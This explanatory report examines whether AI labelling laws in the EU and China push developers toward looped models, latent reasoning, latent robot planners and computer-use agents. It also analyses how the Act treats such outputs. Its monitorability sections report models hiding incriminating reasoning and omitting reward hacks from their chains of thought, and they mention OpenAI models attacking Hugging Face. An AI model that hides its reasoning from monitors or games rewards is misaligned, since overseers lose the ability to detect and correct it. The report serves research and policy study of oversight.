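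Each pass through a looped model takes time and needs its own working memory. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because a third added little for the resources it used. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the gains from further loops as unreliable. The fairest comparison may be SMELT, a September 2026 study summarised by Raschka, which matched looped and ordinary models on computation per token, parameters and memory. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8–18% less training compute to predict text equally well.

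Developers also seem to need to choose looping early. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) cites two teams that added loops to conventionally trained models and found no gain. Nanbeige's developers got better results by training a looped model from scratch than by converting an existing one. A company switching to looping because of a new law might therefore have to pay for a whole new training run.

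Looping appears to have reached a leading product, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, when The Information first reported it in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that looping appeals commercially because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI didn't confirm the design at the time, though Raschka thought it highly likely. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

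Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in reply to the report that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth is roughly how much a model can work out before it must write something down. GPT-4, from 2023, couldn't do much in one step, so Astra presumably still writes out much of its reasoning on hard problems. That would make it very different from Coconut.

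### Robots that plan without pictures

A world model predicts the result of an action, so that a robot can compare its options before it moves. Some world models generate video of each possible future, which is slow. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) instead predicts the latent representation of the future. Its developers at Meta trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a predictor on top using fewer than 62 hours of robot video. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the resulting model could control real robot arms without training on the specific task.

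Suppose the robot has to put a cup on a shelf. A person supplies a picture of the cup on the shelf, and the encoder turns it into a latent representation. The program proposes many sequences of movements and predicts the representation each would lead to. It carries out the first movement of the sequence whose predicted representation is closest to the goal's, then plans again from there. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a successor built on the same encoder, plans this way.

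The robot never needs a picture of its predicted future. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) puts the planning time at about 16 seconds per action, versus about 4 minutes for a comparable planner that generates pixels. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the approach to self-driving cars, cites evidence that a model can also plan better if it never has to reconstruct pixels.

Sixteen seconds is still a long time for a robot to spend on one movement. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) called the performance of earlier planners of this type "promising yet still limited". These systems are still at the research stage. Some newer ones avoid the slow search by using latent prediction inside another kind of robot model, and *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes several of these hybrids.

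That other kind is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces motor commands. Developers usually start with a network trained on pictures and text, so that the robot can use what the network learned about, say, mugs and drawers. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) cites three prominent examples, π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1. π0 refines random noise into movements, as Pelican-Unify does. The papers' titles refer to general robot control and, for π0.5, "open-world generalization", which means coping with unfamiliar places. The approach is attractive because a company can adapt one model to many jobs instead of programming each job separately.

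GR00T N1 is an open model that other developers of humanoid robots can build on. That puts it closer to practical use than a latent planner, but its release doesn't show how many robots on sale run such a model. The legal explanation is especially weak for robots, because text can't directly control a motor, and a company selling a laundry-folding robot never had a text-producing version to abandon.

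### Agents that use a computer

Computer-use agents have gone further into leading products than the other less visible designs. Software around the model sends it a task and a screenshot, and the model predicts a click, key press or scroll. The software performs the action, takes another screenshot and repeats the cycle until the task succeeds or fails. During training, an automatic checker scores the result, and developers use the score to improve the model. Raschka mentions reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs for its models to practise on.

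Raschka gives practical reasons for teaching models to use a computer screen. Many programs have no text interface that a model could use, and developers would rather not wait for someone to build one. Computer use also makes AI useful to people outside the technology industry, who might want help with a tax return, and the demonstrations look impressive. In one, Astra redrew a photograph of Raschka in a browser version of Microsoft Paint, moving the mouse itself. Raschka thought Astra was better than its rivals at computer use, but found the ability in general less mature than writing or coding.

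Action output doesn't require latent reasoning. Astra still writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all customer use of the model with tools for signs of misalignment. Even if the customer sees only the result, the developer can examine the clicks and the written reasoning behind them.

### Motives and dates

Regulation doesn't appear among the reasons these developers give. The fullest account from a leading company is Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026). When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it. If a company trains a model's reasoning to look acceptable, the model may learn to leave out whatever looks bad. A secondary purpose was to stop competitors from training their own models on the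 reasoning. The only legal obligations the essay mentions are ones Pachocki would welcome: mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

These statements are only moderate evidence, because researchers write papers to report methods and scores and may know nothing about what the company's lawyers think. Comparing dates provides a partial check.

| Date | Design | Rule |
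|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Universal Transformer introduces looping | |
| 2022 | Yann LeCun proposes planning with latent predictions | |
| August 2024 | | EU AI Act enters into force |
| October 2024 | π0; Anthropic's first public computer-use agent | |
| December 2024 | Coconut | |
| 2025 | Geiping and colleagues' looped model; V-JEPA 2 | |
| September 2025 | | China's labelling rules take effect |
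| August 2026 | | Marking duties begin to apply in the EU and California |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | |

Looping and latent prediction both predate the Act's entry into force, so these rules can't explain where the ideas came from. The dates are weaker evidence about later work, because Coconut appeared four months after the Act entered into force and companies can respond to a law years before its duties apply. Astra came out a month after the marking duties began, but looping doesn't exempt a chatbot from those duties.

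Companies operating under different laws have worked on similar ways for models to compute more without writing more. Coconut came from Meta, Ouro from the Chinese company ByteDance, and the work of Koriagin and colleagues from the Russian companies Yandex and T-Tech. A shared engineering advantage seems a simpler explanation than law, although big firms sell abroad and may design for the strictest market.

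### What keeps reasoning in words

Even if silent reasoning is more efficient, leading models still write a lot, partly because the architecture of today's language models forces them to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, as Korbak (2025) explains in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Looping relaxes this limit.

The available training data also favours reasoning in words. The internet contains an enormous amount of written human reasoning, and there is no comparable supply of reasoning in latent representations. *SLPO* (2026) points out that even the latent methods depend on text, because developers typically train them to compress written reasoning.

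Reinforcement learning, which has done much to improve reasoning models, creates another difficulty. Usually, a model tries a problem many times, and the training program makes the tokens in its successful attempts more probable. This requires a probability for every token, but a latent step has none because the model doesn't choose it from a list. *SLPO* proposes a way around this, so the difficulty may be temporary.

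Developers also use the written steps to find out what has gone wrong. In a blog post, OpenAI says it reads them to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Kahn quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that gave up the written steps would find it harder to investigate its own failures.

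Safety teams have tried to turn this interest into a norm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the damage to monitoring a "significant con" of latent reasoning in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It suggests that a developer might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but harder to monitor. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went further and said that Astra, if the reports were true, seemed to cross one of the industry's few red lines.

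Customers probably have less influence on the design. Some may want to see how a model reached its answer, but OpenAI has hidden most of the reasoning from them since o1 and still sells a great deal of AI. A user who has only seen summaries might not notice if there were less reasoning behind them.

In Europe, regulation gives developers some reason to keep reasoning readable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that the EU's code of practice requires developers to send the AI Office their evaluations of how well people can monitor their models. This is only a duty to report, but it makes a decline in monitorability harder to hide.

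All these forces may outweigh a small gain in performance. They would be much less likely to outweigh a tenfold gain in efficiency from silent reasoning, which was the median guess in the informal survey of safety researchers described earlier.

### What inspectors lose

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a joint statement on written reasoning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a readable chain of thought offers a rare chance to spot an AI system's intent to misbehave, though they accept that some misbehaviour would still get through. They also warn that this opportunity may be fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their design decisions would affect it.

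Intent is hard to recover from actions alone. A log might show that an agent deleted a file, while its written reasoning could show whether it thought the file was a duplicate or was covering up a failed test. An inspector would respond differently to each. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced a set of tests and a score for tracking how effective such monitoring is over time.

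Monitorability has since fallen. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. The drop is encouraging, but less so than it would be for an equally readable model, because it could reflect less misbehaviour or less detection.

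It would be easy to blame looping, but the evidence points to broader causes. Raschka notes that the decline mostly accompanies shorter, less informative reasoning, which could simply result from a more capable model needing fewer steps. Pachocki offers three explanations:

- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
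- Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, lets a model do more without writing anything down.

Later measurements support the last of these. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better before further training can also solve harder problems without written reasoning. Some architecture changes had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers more evidence for the link between better prediction and unwritten reasoning.

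This is probably the best evidence for the view that law isn't driving the change. Every developer wants a model that predicts text better, and better prediction seems to come with some loss of readable reasoning. A labelling rule didn't cause that loss, and repealing the rule wouldn't reverse it.

A model can also keep writing out its reasoning while that reasoning becomes less useful, and an inspector who checks only that a chain of thought exists would miss the change. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an analysis in Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon of a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training put pressure on the written reasoning itself. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, the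 model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its final output. Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tried the method on three deliberately degraded models, and it made all three easier to monitor. They acknowledge that it is uncertain whether the gains survive further training. Pachocki hopes to combine reading the written steps with monitors that have direct access to the network's internals.

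An inspector has even less to examine when a robot plans in latent representations. *From Generation to Simulation* notes that such a planner produces no readable pixel output, and that ordinary software can't interpret its latent representations. This matters most after an accident, when investigators want to know whether the robot predicted the collision.

### Why a design survives

The engineers mainly explain why someone built a design. A company decides again with each new product whether to keep that design, and its reasons can change.

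Suppose a company makes warehouse robots that show their operators a short video of each planned movement. It drops the video because generating it takes too long. Two years later, faster chips make the delay trivial, and the operators would like the video back. If the law by then requires the company to mark and document all generated video, the company may decide that restoring it isn't worth the effort. The law would then be why the robots still show no video, but the original design documents would still list speed as the reason.

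Law could affect the spread of a design in the same way. Kahn reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because rivals might copy the technique and take it further. Those rivals would copy it for performance, but lighter legal duties could persuade companies that wouldn't think the performance gain alone was worth the trouble.

The effect would be strongest where two designs perform about equally well and the law treats them differently. Looping meets only the first condition, because its estimated saving in training compute is modest and it doesn't change the legal duties that apply to a chatbot. Agents and robots are better candidates.

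Asking developers why they first chose a design won't settle this question. The comparison between countries suggested earlier would be more informative, particularly for an unrendered design that had lost its speed advantage.

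## What European Union law covers and leaves out

Only some of the EU AI Act's scope rules depend on the form of a system's output. A developer who turns a chatbot into an agent may escape one set of duties while the rest of the Act still applies.

### The layers of the Act

The broadest definition is that of an AI system in Article 3(1), which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence ...". The words "such as" leave the list open. The chatbot, video generator, browser agent and robot controller described earlier all fit, since a click changes a virtual environment and a motor command changes a physical one.

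Meeting this definition alone brings few duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires providers and deployers (organisations that use a system in their work) to support their staff's understanding of AI, but does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

The heavier duties apply to narrower categories, some of which don't depend on the type of output. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. A program that rejects job applicants is high-risk whether it writes a page of reasons or only moves files between folders.

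Under the EU's AI Act, output matters mainly in Article 50 and in the Commission's test for general-purpose AI models. Article 50(1) requires disclosure for systems that interact with people, and Article 50(2) requires marking of synthetic audio, images, video and text. Both duties apply to a chatbot that draws pictures during a conversation.

### A closed list of content

In paragraph 60 of its July 2026 guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission calls the list in Article 50(2) exhaustive. The article has no catch-all clause for content that merely resembles the four listed types. Lawmakers did include such a clause in the 2026 amendments, where the new ban on AI systems that make intimate pictures of people without their consent covers "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material".

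The list is slightly flexible, because paragraph 60 allows the meaning of each type to change with technology. The Commission could decide that a new display format counts as an image, but it would be much harder to fit a motor command, or the feel of a handshake through a robotic glove, into any of the listed types.

Under paragraph 61, the marking duty covers 3D images, 3D audio, and virtual reality, which counts as video because it is a sequence of images over time. The provider has to mark only the final form of the asset, not the files used to generate it, such as point clouds (sets of positions in space) and meshes (surfaces built from small polygons). A company that generates a virtual tour of a house would mark the tour but not the mesh.

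Under paragraph 63, the provider must mark any text, pictures, audio or video that an agent's action produces and that people can perceive. An agent's e-mail to a hotel therefore needs a mark, but a web request or a browser action doesn't. This contradicts Chan's 2025 reading, which would have extended marking to an agent's clicks.

The same paragraph excludes intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. A developer gains nothing under Article 50(2) by replacing written reasoning with latent reasoning, because neither needs a mark. The guidelines are less clear about reasoning that the product shows its user, which looks a lot like ordinary text.

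Paragraph 68 excludes four more kinds of output:

- Short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, such as single words and image captions.
- Source code, including database queries, some structured data files, and comments in ordinary language that form part of the code.
- Output that goes only from machine to machine, which other software processes automatically without any exposure to people. Messages between agents are one example.
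- Intermediate material in closed industrial or product-development workflows, such as the unfinished stages of a film. The finished film still needs a mark.

An agent's typical command falls under several of these exclusions at once. For example, a click written as a string of characters is short, goes straight to another program, and is a browser action. So, at least in the Commission's view, an agent that writes its clicks as text doesn't "generate text" for the purposes of marking.

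The exclusion for machine-to-machine output applies only while people don't perceive the output. A provider therefore has a stronger claim to it if customers can't read the messages its agents send one another. This rewards hiding the messages, as critics of output triggers would predict, but the reward is probably small because a provider whose agents also write to people needs a marking system anyway.

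### What agents must disclose

The Commission reads the duty in Article 50(1) as applying when an AI system is meant to interact directly with people (paragraph 30). This leaves out spam filters, recommender systems and robots that assemble electronics in a closed factory. Paragraph 31 covers any agent that can interact with the person instructing it or with others while it does its task.

A chatbot can usually meet the duty with one prominent notice before the conversation starts. An agent should disclose whom it acts for and also identify itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result. This applies even when it relies on another AI system's output. The duty also covers agents that work through other agents, if one of those deals with a person.

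A browser agent buying a train ticket should disclose that it is an AI when it asks the passenger to approve the payment, and again when it reports the booking. If it writes to the railway's staff about a lost seat reservation, it should also disclose that it is acting for that passenger. A developer who replaces a chatbot with an agent therefore avoids some marking requirements but has more disclosures to make.

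These notices tell people that an AI is acting but don't give them a record of what it did. Article 50(1) only requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. The duty to name the person behind the agent comes from the guidelines, which aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a company could ask it to reject the guidelines' broader reading.

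### The test for general-purpose models

Article 50 applies to AI systems, the finished products, and the Act sets separate duties for the general-purpose AI models that many of those products are built on. Article 3(63) defines such a model by what it can do, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house.

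A model meets the simpler test in the European Commission's guidelines, described earlier, if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP of compute and can generate language (as text or speech) or generate images or video from text.

The threshold of 10²³ FLOP is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model of that size would reach the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³).

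Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison, notes that the consultation draft proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP and the ability to generate text or images as criteria. The Commission raised the threshold to 10²³ FLOP because the examples below that level were research models from universities and non-profits, which the Commission didn't consider representative of what the Act should cover.

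The July 2025 version of the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models appears to be the one in force. The Commission's page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's briefing gives both April and July 2026 as publication dates for guidelines on these models, but it describes the same 10²³ threshold as the 2025 version.

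The test leaves out the chess and weather models mentioned earlier. Under paragraph 20, an unusually general model can count as general-purpose even if it fails the test, and a narrow model doesn't count even if it passes. For example, a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP passes because it produces text, but it isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe.

The Commission's other examples of such exceptions, including models for sharpening images and composing music, also pass the test but are excluded as too narrow. The Commission gives no example of a model that fails the test but still counts.

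A wordless robot model would be the obvious candidate. If it can fold towels, stack shelves and wire a plug, those could count as three distinct tasks or as one task, moving an arm. The Commission doesn't explain how to count them, so a developer could reasonably argue either way.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which triggers duties on safety evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity. Because the presumption covers only general-purpose models, a model that produced only actions could use 10²⁶ FLOP without triggering any of these duties, unless it qualified under paragraph 20. This is probably the most important place where the form of output affects coverage in EU law, although the paragraph 20 exception gives the Commission a way to respond.

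A developer could also start from a model that already passes the test, as Collins and colleagues did when they turned a video generator into a robot controller. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. The original provider would still have its duties, but fulfilling them might reveal little about the controller.

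### Two meanings of "text"

A footnote in the guidelines on general-purpose models states that text includes code. The Article 50 guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty, even though it consists of text characters. A company's model could therefore count as general-purpose because it writes code, while the company would not have to mark any of that code.

The footnote gives no reason for the difference, but it fits the aims of the two duties. The ability to write programs is good evidence that a model is capable, while a computer runs code the same way whether a person or a model wrote it.

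The code exclusion covers markup languages, including the one used to write web pages. A model could write a fake news story as a web page, with the headline and paragraphs inside the markup. Under a literal reading, the whole file would count as source code, even though the reader sees an article. The sensible reading is that the article needs a mark but the markup around it doesn't, because the article is what people are meant to read.

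### Machinery and robots

The 2026 amendments changed how the Act treats robots more than the guidelines did. The Act's high-risk rules originally applied directly to AI safety components in machinery that needed a safety assessment by an outside body. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, mostly those on classification, real-world testing and amendments to other laws.

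The replacement rules will come through the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and incident reporting, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, points out that the machinery law's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime, even though there are no harmonised standards for AI under that law yet.

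These rules depend on safety, not on what the robot outputs. A controller that plans in latent representations is treated no more lightly than one that generates images of the future it predicts. Under the amendments, AI used only for convenience or to improve performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Software that decides which towel to fold first would not count, but software that controls the force of an arm next to a person should.

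The move also affects transparency, because Article 50 isn't among the articles that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery. Read literally, the Act does not require such AI to disclose that it is AI. Yet the Commission's guidelines, published 12 days after the amending regulation was signed, name humanoid robots as examples of interactive systems.

One can reconcile the two by treating a robot as several AI systems. The part that keeps people safe would fall under machinery law, and the part that talks to them would fall under Article 50. This works if the parts are separate programs, but it works badly for a design like Pelican-Unify, in which one network produces words, video and movement together.

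The move affects AI systems but does not change the duties on general-purpose models. A company that supplies a language model to a robot maker still has to document the model.

### Dates and fines

The Act takes effect in stages, and the 2026 amendments postponed several of them.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
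| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, for the most part; Commission enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by generative systems already on the market before August; the ban on AI for non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
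| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products; deadline for the new machinery requirements |

The marking duty has therefore only just taken full effect. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms the December date for existing systems. Developers who changed a design in 2025 could have done so in anticipation of the duty, but they could not yet have seen how strictly regulators would enforce it.

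A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, and for the slightly larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion can be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €5 million can be fined up to €150,000.

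Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is the same for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can also evaluate those models and restrict their access to the market.

The amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises many AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. The Office can order a company to provide access to such a system and explain how it works. If the company refuses to submit to an investigation, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

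This power matters for hidden capability because it applies even if the system shows nothing to the public. Inspectors could ask for latent representations as well as text, but they would still need a way to interpret the representations.

### The four example systems

The results for the four systems are as follows.

| System | Disclosure under Article 50(1) | Marking under Article 50(2) | Test for general-purpose models |
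|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes, except for very short outputs and code | Its model passes above 10²³ FLOP |
| Video generator | Probably, if people prompt it directly | Yes | Its model passes above 10²³ FLOP |
| Browser agent | Yes, with the extra duties on agents | Only for content people perceive, such as e-mails | Its language model passes above 10²³ FLOP |
| Robot controller | Only if it interacts with people, and perhaps not if it is high-risk machinery | No | Fails, but paragraph 20 could bring it in |

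The video generator's disclosure duty is the least certain entry in the first column. The Commission counts a single prompt followed by a single reply as an interaction, so the duty seems to cover the generator. But the Commission's examples of systems outside the duty include software that shows a customer how clothes or furniture would look. The Act also exempts interactions that are obviously with an AI, so a product sold as an AI video generator might not need a notice.

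A browser agent that books a train can do some things the law covers and others it leaves out, all during one errand. Its clicks don't need to be marked as AI-generated, and neither does a short booking number. If the train is cancelled and the agent writes a complaint, the complaint needs to be marked, and the railway employee who handles it should learn that an AI is involved.

The firm imagined earlier, which replaced a chatbot that gave share tips with an agent that placed the trades, would save little under EU law beyond the cost of marking text. It would no longer have any advice to mark, but it would still have to disclose that customers are dealing with AI, and more often than before. Share trading isn't among the Act's high-risk uses, so the switch wouldn't change the firm's duties under the high-risk rules. The company that supplies the underlying language model would keep all of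 its duties.

### Pictures sent as latent data

A harder case arises when a company sends its users something that isn't yet an image. Suppose a user types a description into a phone app, and a model on the company's server produces a latent representation of the image. In one common design, this is a grid of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. A decoder in the app turns them into an image with 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 colour values, 48 times as many. The company argues that it has no duty to mark because it sends only the latent representation, never an image.

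This design could save bandwidth and leave some of the computation to the phone, so the company would have a sound engineering reason for it. An investigator couldn't infer a legal motive from the design alone.

Several passages in the guidelines seem to help the company. The list of content types is exhaustive, and a grid of latent numbers isn't on it. The server sends the grid from one machine to another. A mesh is also data that a device turns into pictures, and it needs no mark. Paragraph 64 excludes content produced by simple data processing, such as a rendered frame, so the company could describe the phone's work as mere rendering.

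These arguments are weak when the same company supplies the server and the app. The exclusion for machine-to-machine output applies only if people are not exposed to that output, and here the user sees the picture a moment later. Paragraph 61 exempts the mesh because the provider marks the final form of the asset, and here the final form is the picture. The decoder may only convert numbers, but an AI model chose what the picture shows.

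The company's reason for exempting latent data from the duty would also exempt almost every digital image. A JPEG, the usual format for photographs online, is compressed data, and like latent data it can't be seen until a device decodes it.

The company should therefore mark the picture under Article 50(2), even with the new format. Paragraph 74 lets it do so at any stage, so it could watermark the latent data in a way that survives decoding, or have the app add a watermark after decoding.

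The answer is less clear if two companies divide the work. Suppose the first sells latent data to app developers, and the second puts its own name on an app that includes a decoder. The second company offers the public a product that generates pictures, so it looks like the provider of the system and has to make sure the pictures carry a mark. It may rely on a mark the first company has added, but if there isn't one, it has to add its own.

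In the most difficult version, there is no second company, and the first company sells latent data directly to users, who download a free, open-source decoder from somebody else. Under paragraph 24, people who release open-source components have no duties under Article 50 if the component isn't itself an AI system. A decoder that can't produce anything new without the server's data might qualify for this exemption. The first company and the decoder's author would then both deny having duties under Article 50, arguing that one supplies numbers and the other a tool.

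The company's best precedent is the mesh, because a provider can apparently sell an AI-generated mesh without a mark and leave the rendering to the customer's software. But a person with a mesh still chooses the viewpoint, the lighting and the background. With latent data, the model has fixed nearly all of these before the data leaves the server, and the user can only choose whether to reveal the picture. The company is therefore much more like the seller of a JPEG than the seller of a mesh, and a court that looked at the purpose of the marking duty would probably hold it responsible.

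A court that kept to the list of four types could reach the opposite result. If the list had a catch-all clause like the one in the ban on intimate images, the company would also have to argue that latent data which becomes a picture isn't "similar material".

The trick would help the company less under the rules on general-purpose models. The company might claim that its model no longer meets the Commission's test because it no longer generates images from text. But the model would have the same abilities as before, and paragraph 20 lets the Commission consider those abilities directly.

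## What China's labelling rules cover and leave out

China's labelling rules have the catch-all wording that the EU's marking duty lacks. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, list text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, then add "other information". On its own, that phrase could cover almost any AI output, but the Measures bind only certain companies, which narrows its reach considerably.

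### What "other information" means

In Chinese, the list in Article 3 ends with 等信息, where 等 means "and so on" and 信息 means "information". English versions differ. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), from an archive of AI laws, has "or other information". An English copy of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025) has "and other information". Qiao's news report *China's New AI Content Labeling Rules Take Effect* (2025) has "related outputs". The law-firm summary *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) leaves the phrase out.

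Qiao's version could mislead anyone asking whether the rules cover agents. A mouse click is an output, but it is hard to call it the same kind of information as a picture or a song. The phrase more plausibly covers new types of content, such as a handshake felt through a robotic glove, which would hardly fit the EU's list.

The character 等 can also close a complete list, so a company could argue that Article 3 has no catch-all clause. Article 4 makes that reading unlikely, because it specifies how to label each of the five listed types and then requires providers in "other" generation scenarios to add a prominent label that suits their application.

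### Who has to label

Article 2 limits the Measures to providers of online information services that already fall under earlier rules. There are three sets:

- The rules on recommendation algorithms, from March 2022, cover services that use algorithms to push online information to users.
- The rules on deep synthesis, from January 2023, cover online information services that use AI to generate or alter text, voices, music, images or virtual people.
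- The rules on generative AI services date from August 2023.

Article 2 is almost circular in the English copy of the official notice, because it applies the Measures to providers who label content "in accordance with" the three earlier sets of rules. The Chinese text instead covers providers in the circumstances those earlier rules describe. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* includes the Chinese text beside a translation.

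The recommendation rules include algorithms for scheduling and decisions, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the Chinese law firm Han Kun. They might therefore cover some systems that act, such as a delivery app's program for assigning couriers. But Article 2 determines only who has to label, and the app's operator would have nothing to label unless the program also generated content.

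The rules therefore cover a product only if it is the right kind of service and produces the right kind of output. Within online services, "other information" is a catch-all for new media formats. It doesn't bring in a factory robot, because Article 2 excludes the robot whatever it produces.

The phrase "other information" would help the rules cover the phone app described earlier, which receives a picture as latent data and decodes it on the phone. The company offers an online service that generates pictures, so Article 2 wouldn't exempt it. To avoid the rules, it would have to argue that a grid of numbers the phone turns into a picture a moment later isn't "other information".

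### Visible and hidden labels

An explicit label is one that users can see or hear. Providers must add one only where a service might confuse or mislead the public, a condition from the deep synthesis rules. An implicit label is embedded in a file's data, where users are unlikely to notice it. Providers must add one to the metadata of every generated file, which is the descriptive information at the start of the file.

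A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the details. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates it in full.

| Output | Visible label |
|---|---|
| Text | Words saying that AI generated or synthesised it, or a superscript "AI", at the start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Image | Words at an edge or corner, at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side |
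| Audio | A spoken notice at normal speed, or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI" |
| Video | Words at an edge or corner of the opening frame, at least 5% as tall as its shortest side, for at least two seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words at an edge or corner of the opening frame, with the same minimum height |
| Screen where a user interacts with AI | Words that stay on display near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen |
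| Other generated content | A prominent label, but no set method |
| Clicks, motor commands, messages between programs, latent representations | None |

For a video of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, the words must be at least 54 pixels tall (0.05 × 1,080).

The implicit label is a short string in a metadata field called "AIGC". It contains the provider's name or code, a unique number for the content, and a 1 if AI generated the content, a 2 if it may have, or a 3 if someone suspects it did. Social media platforms must check for this label. A platform that finds one must tell the public that the content is AI-generated (Inside Privacy, 2025). If the label is missing, the platform must still add a warning when the user declares the content AI-generated or the platform detects other signs that it is.

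China doesn't require watermarks. In published answers, the regulator explains that watermarks in media files and hidden labels in text are still technically difficult or may raise companies' costs. The same problem led California to drop text from its marking duty, but China kept text by accepting a label that anyone can type.

The hidden label also requires a file. A click sent to a website or a command sent to a motor usually has no file header to hold it.

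### Rules on agents

In May 2026, three government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on agents. The document defines an agent as an intelligent system "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. This definition doesn't depend on the form of the system's output.

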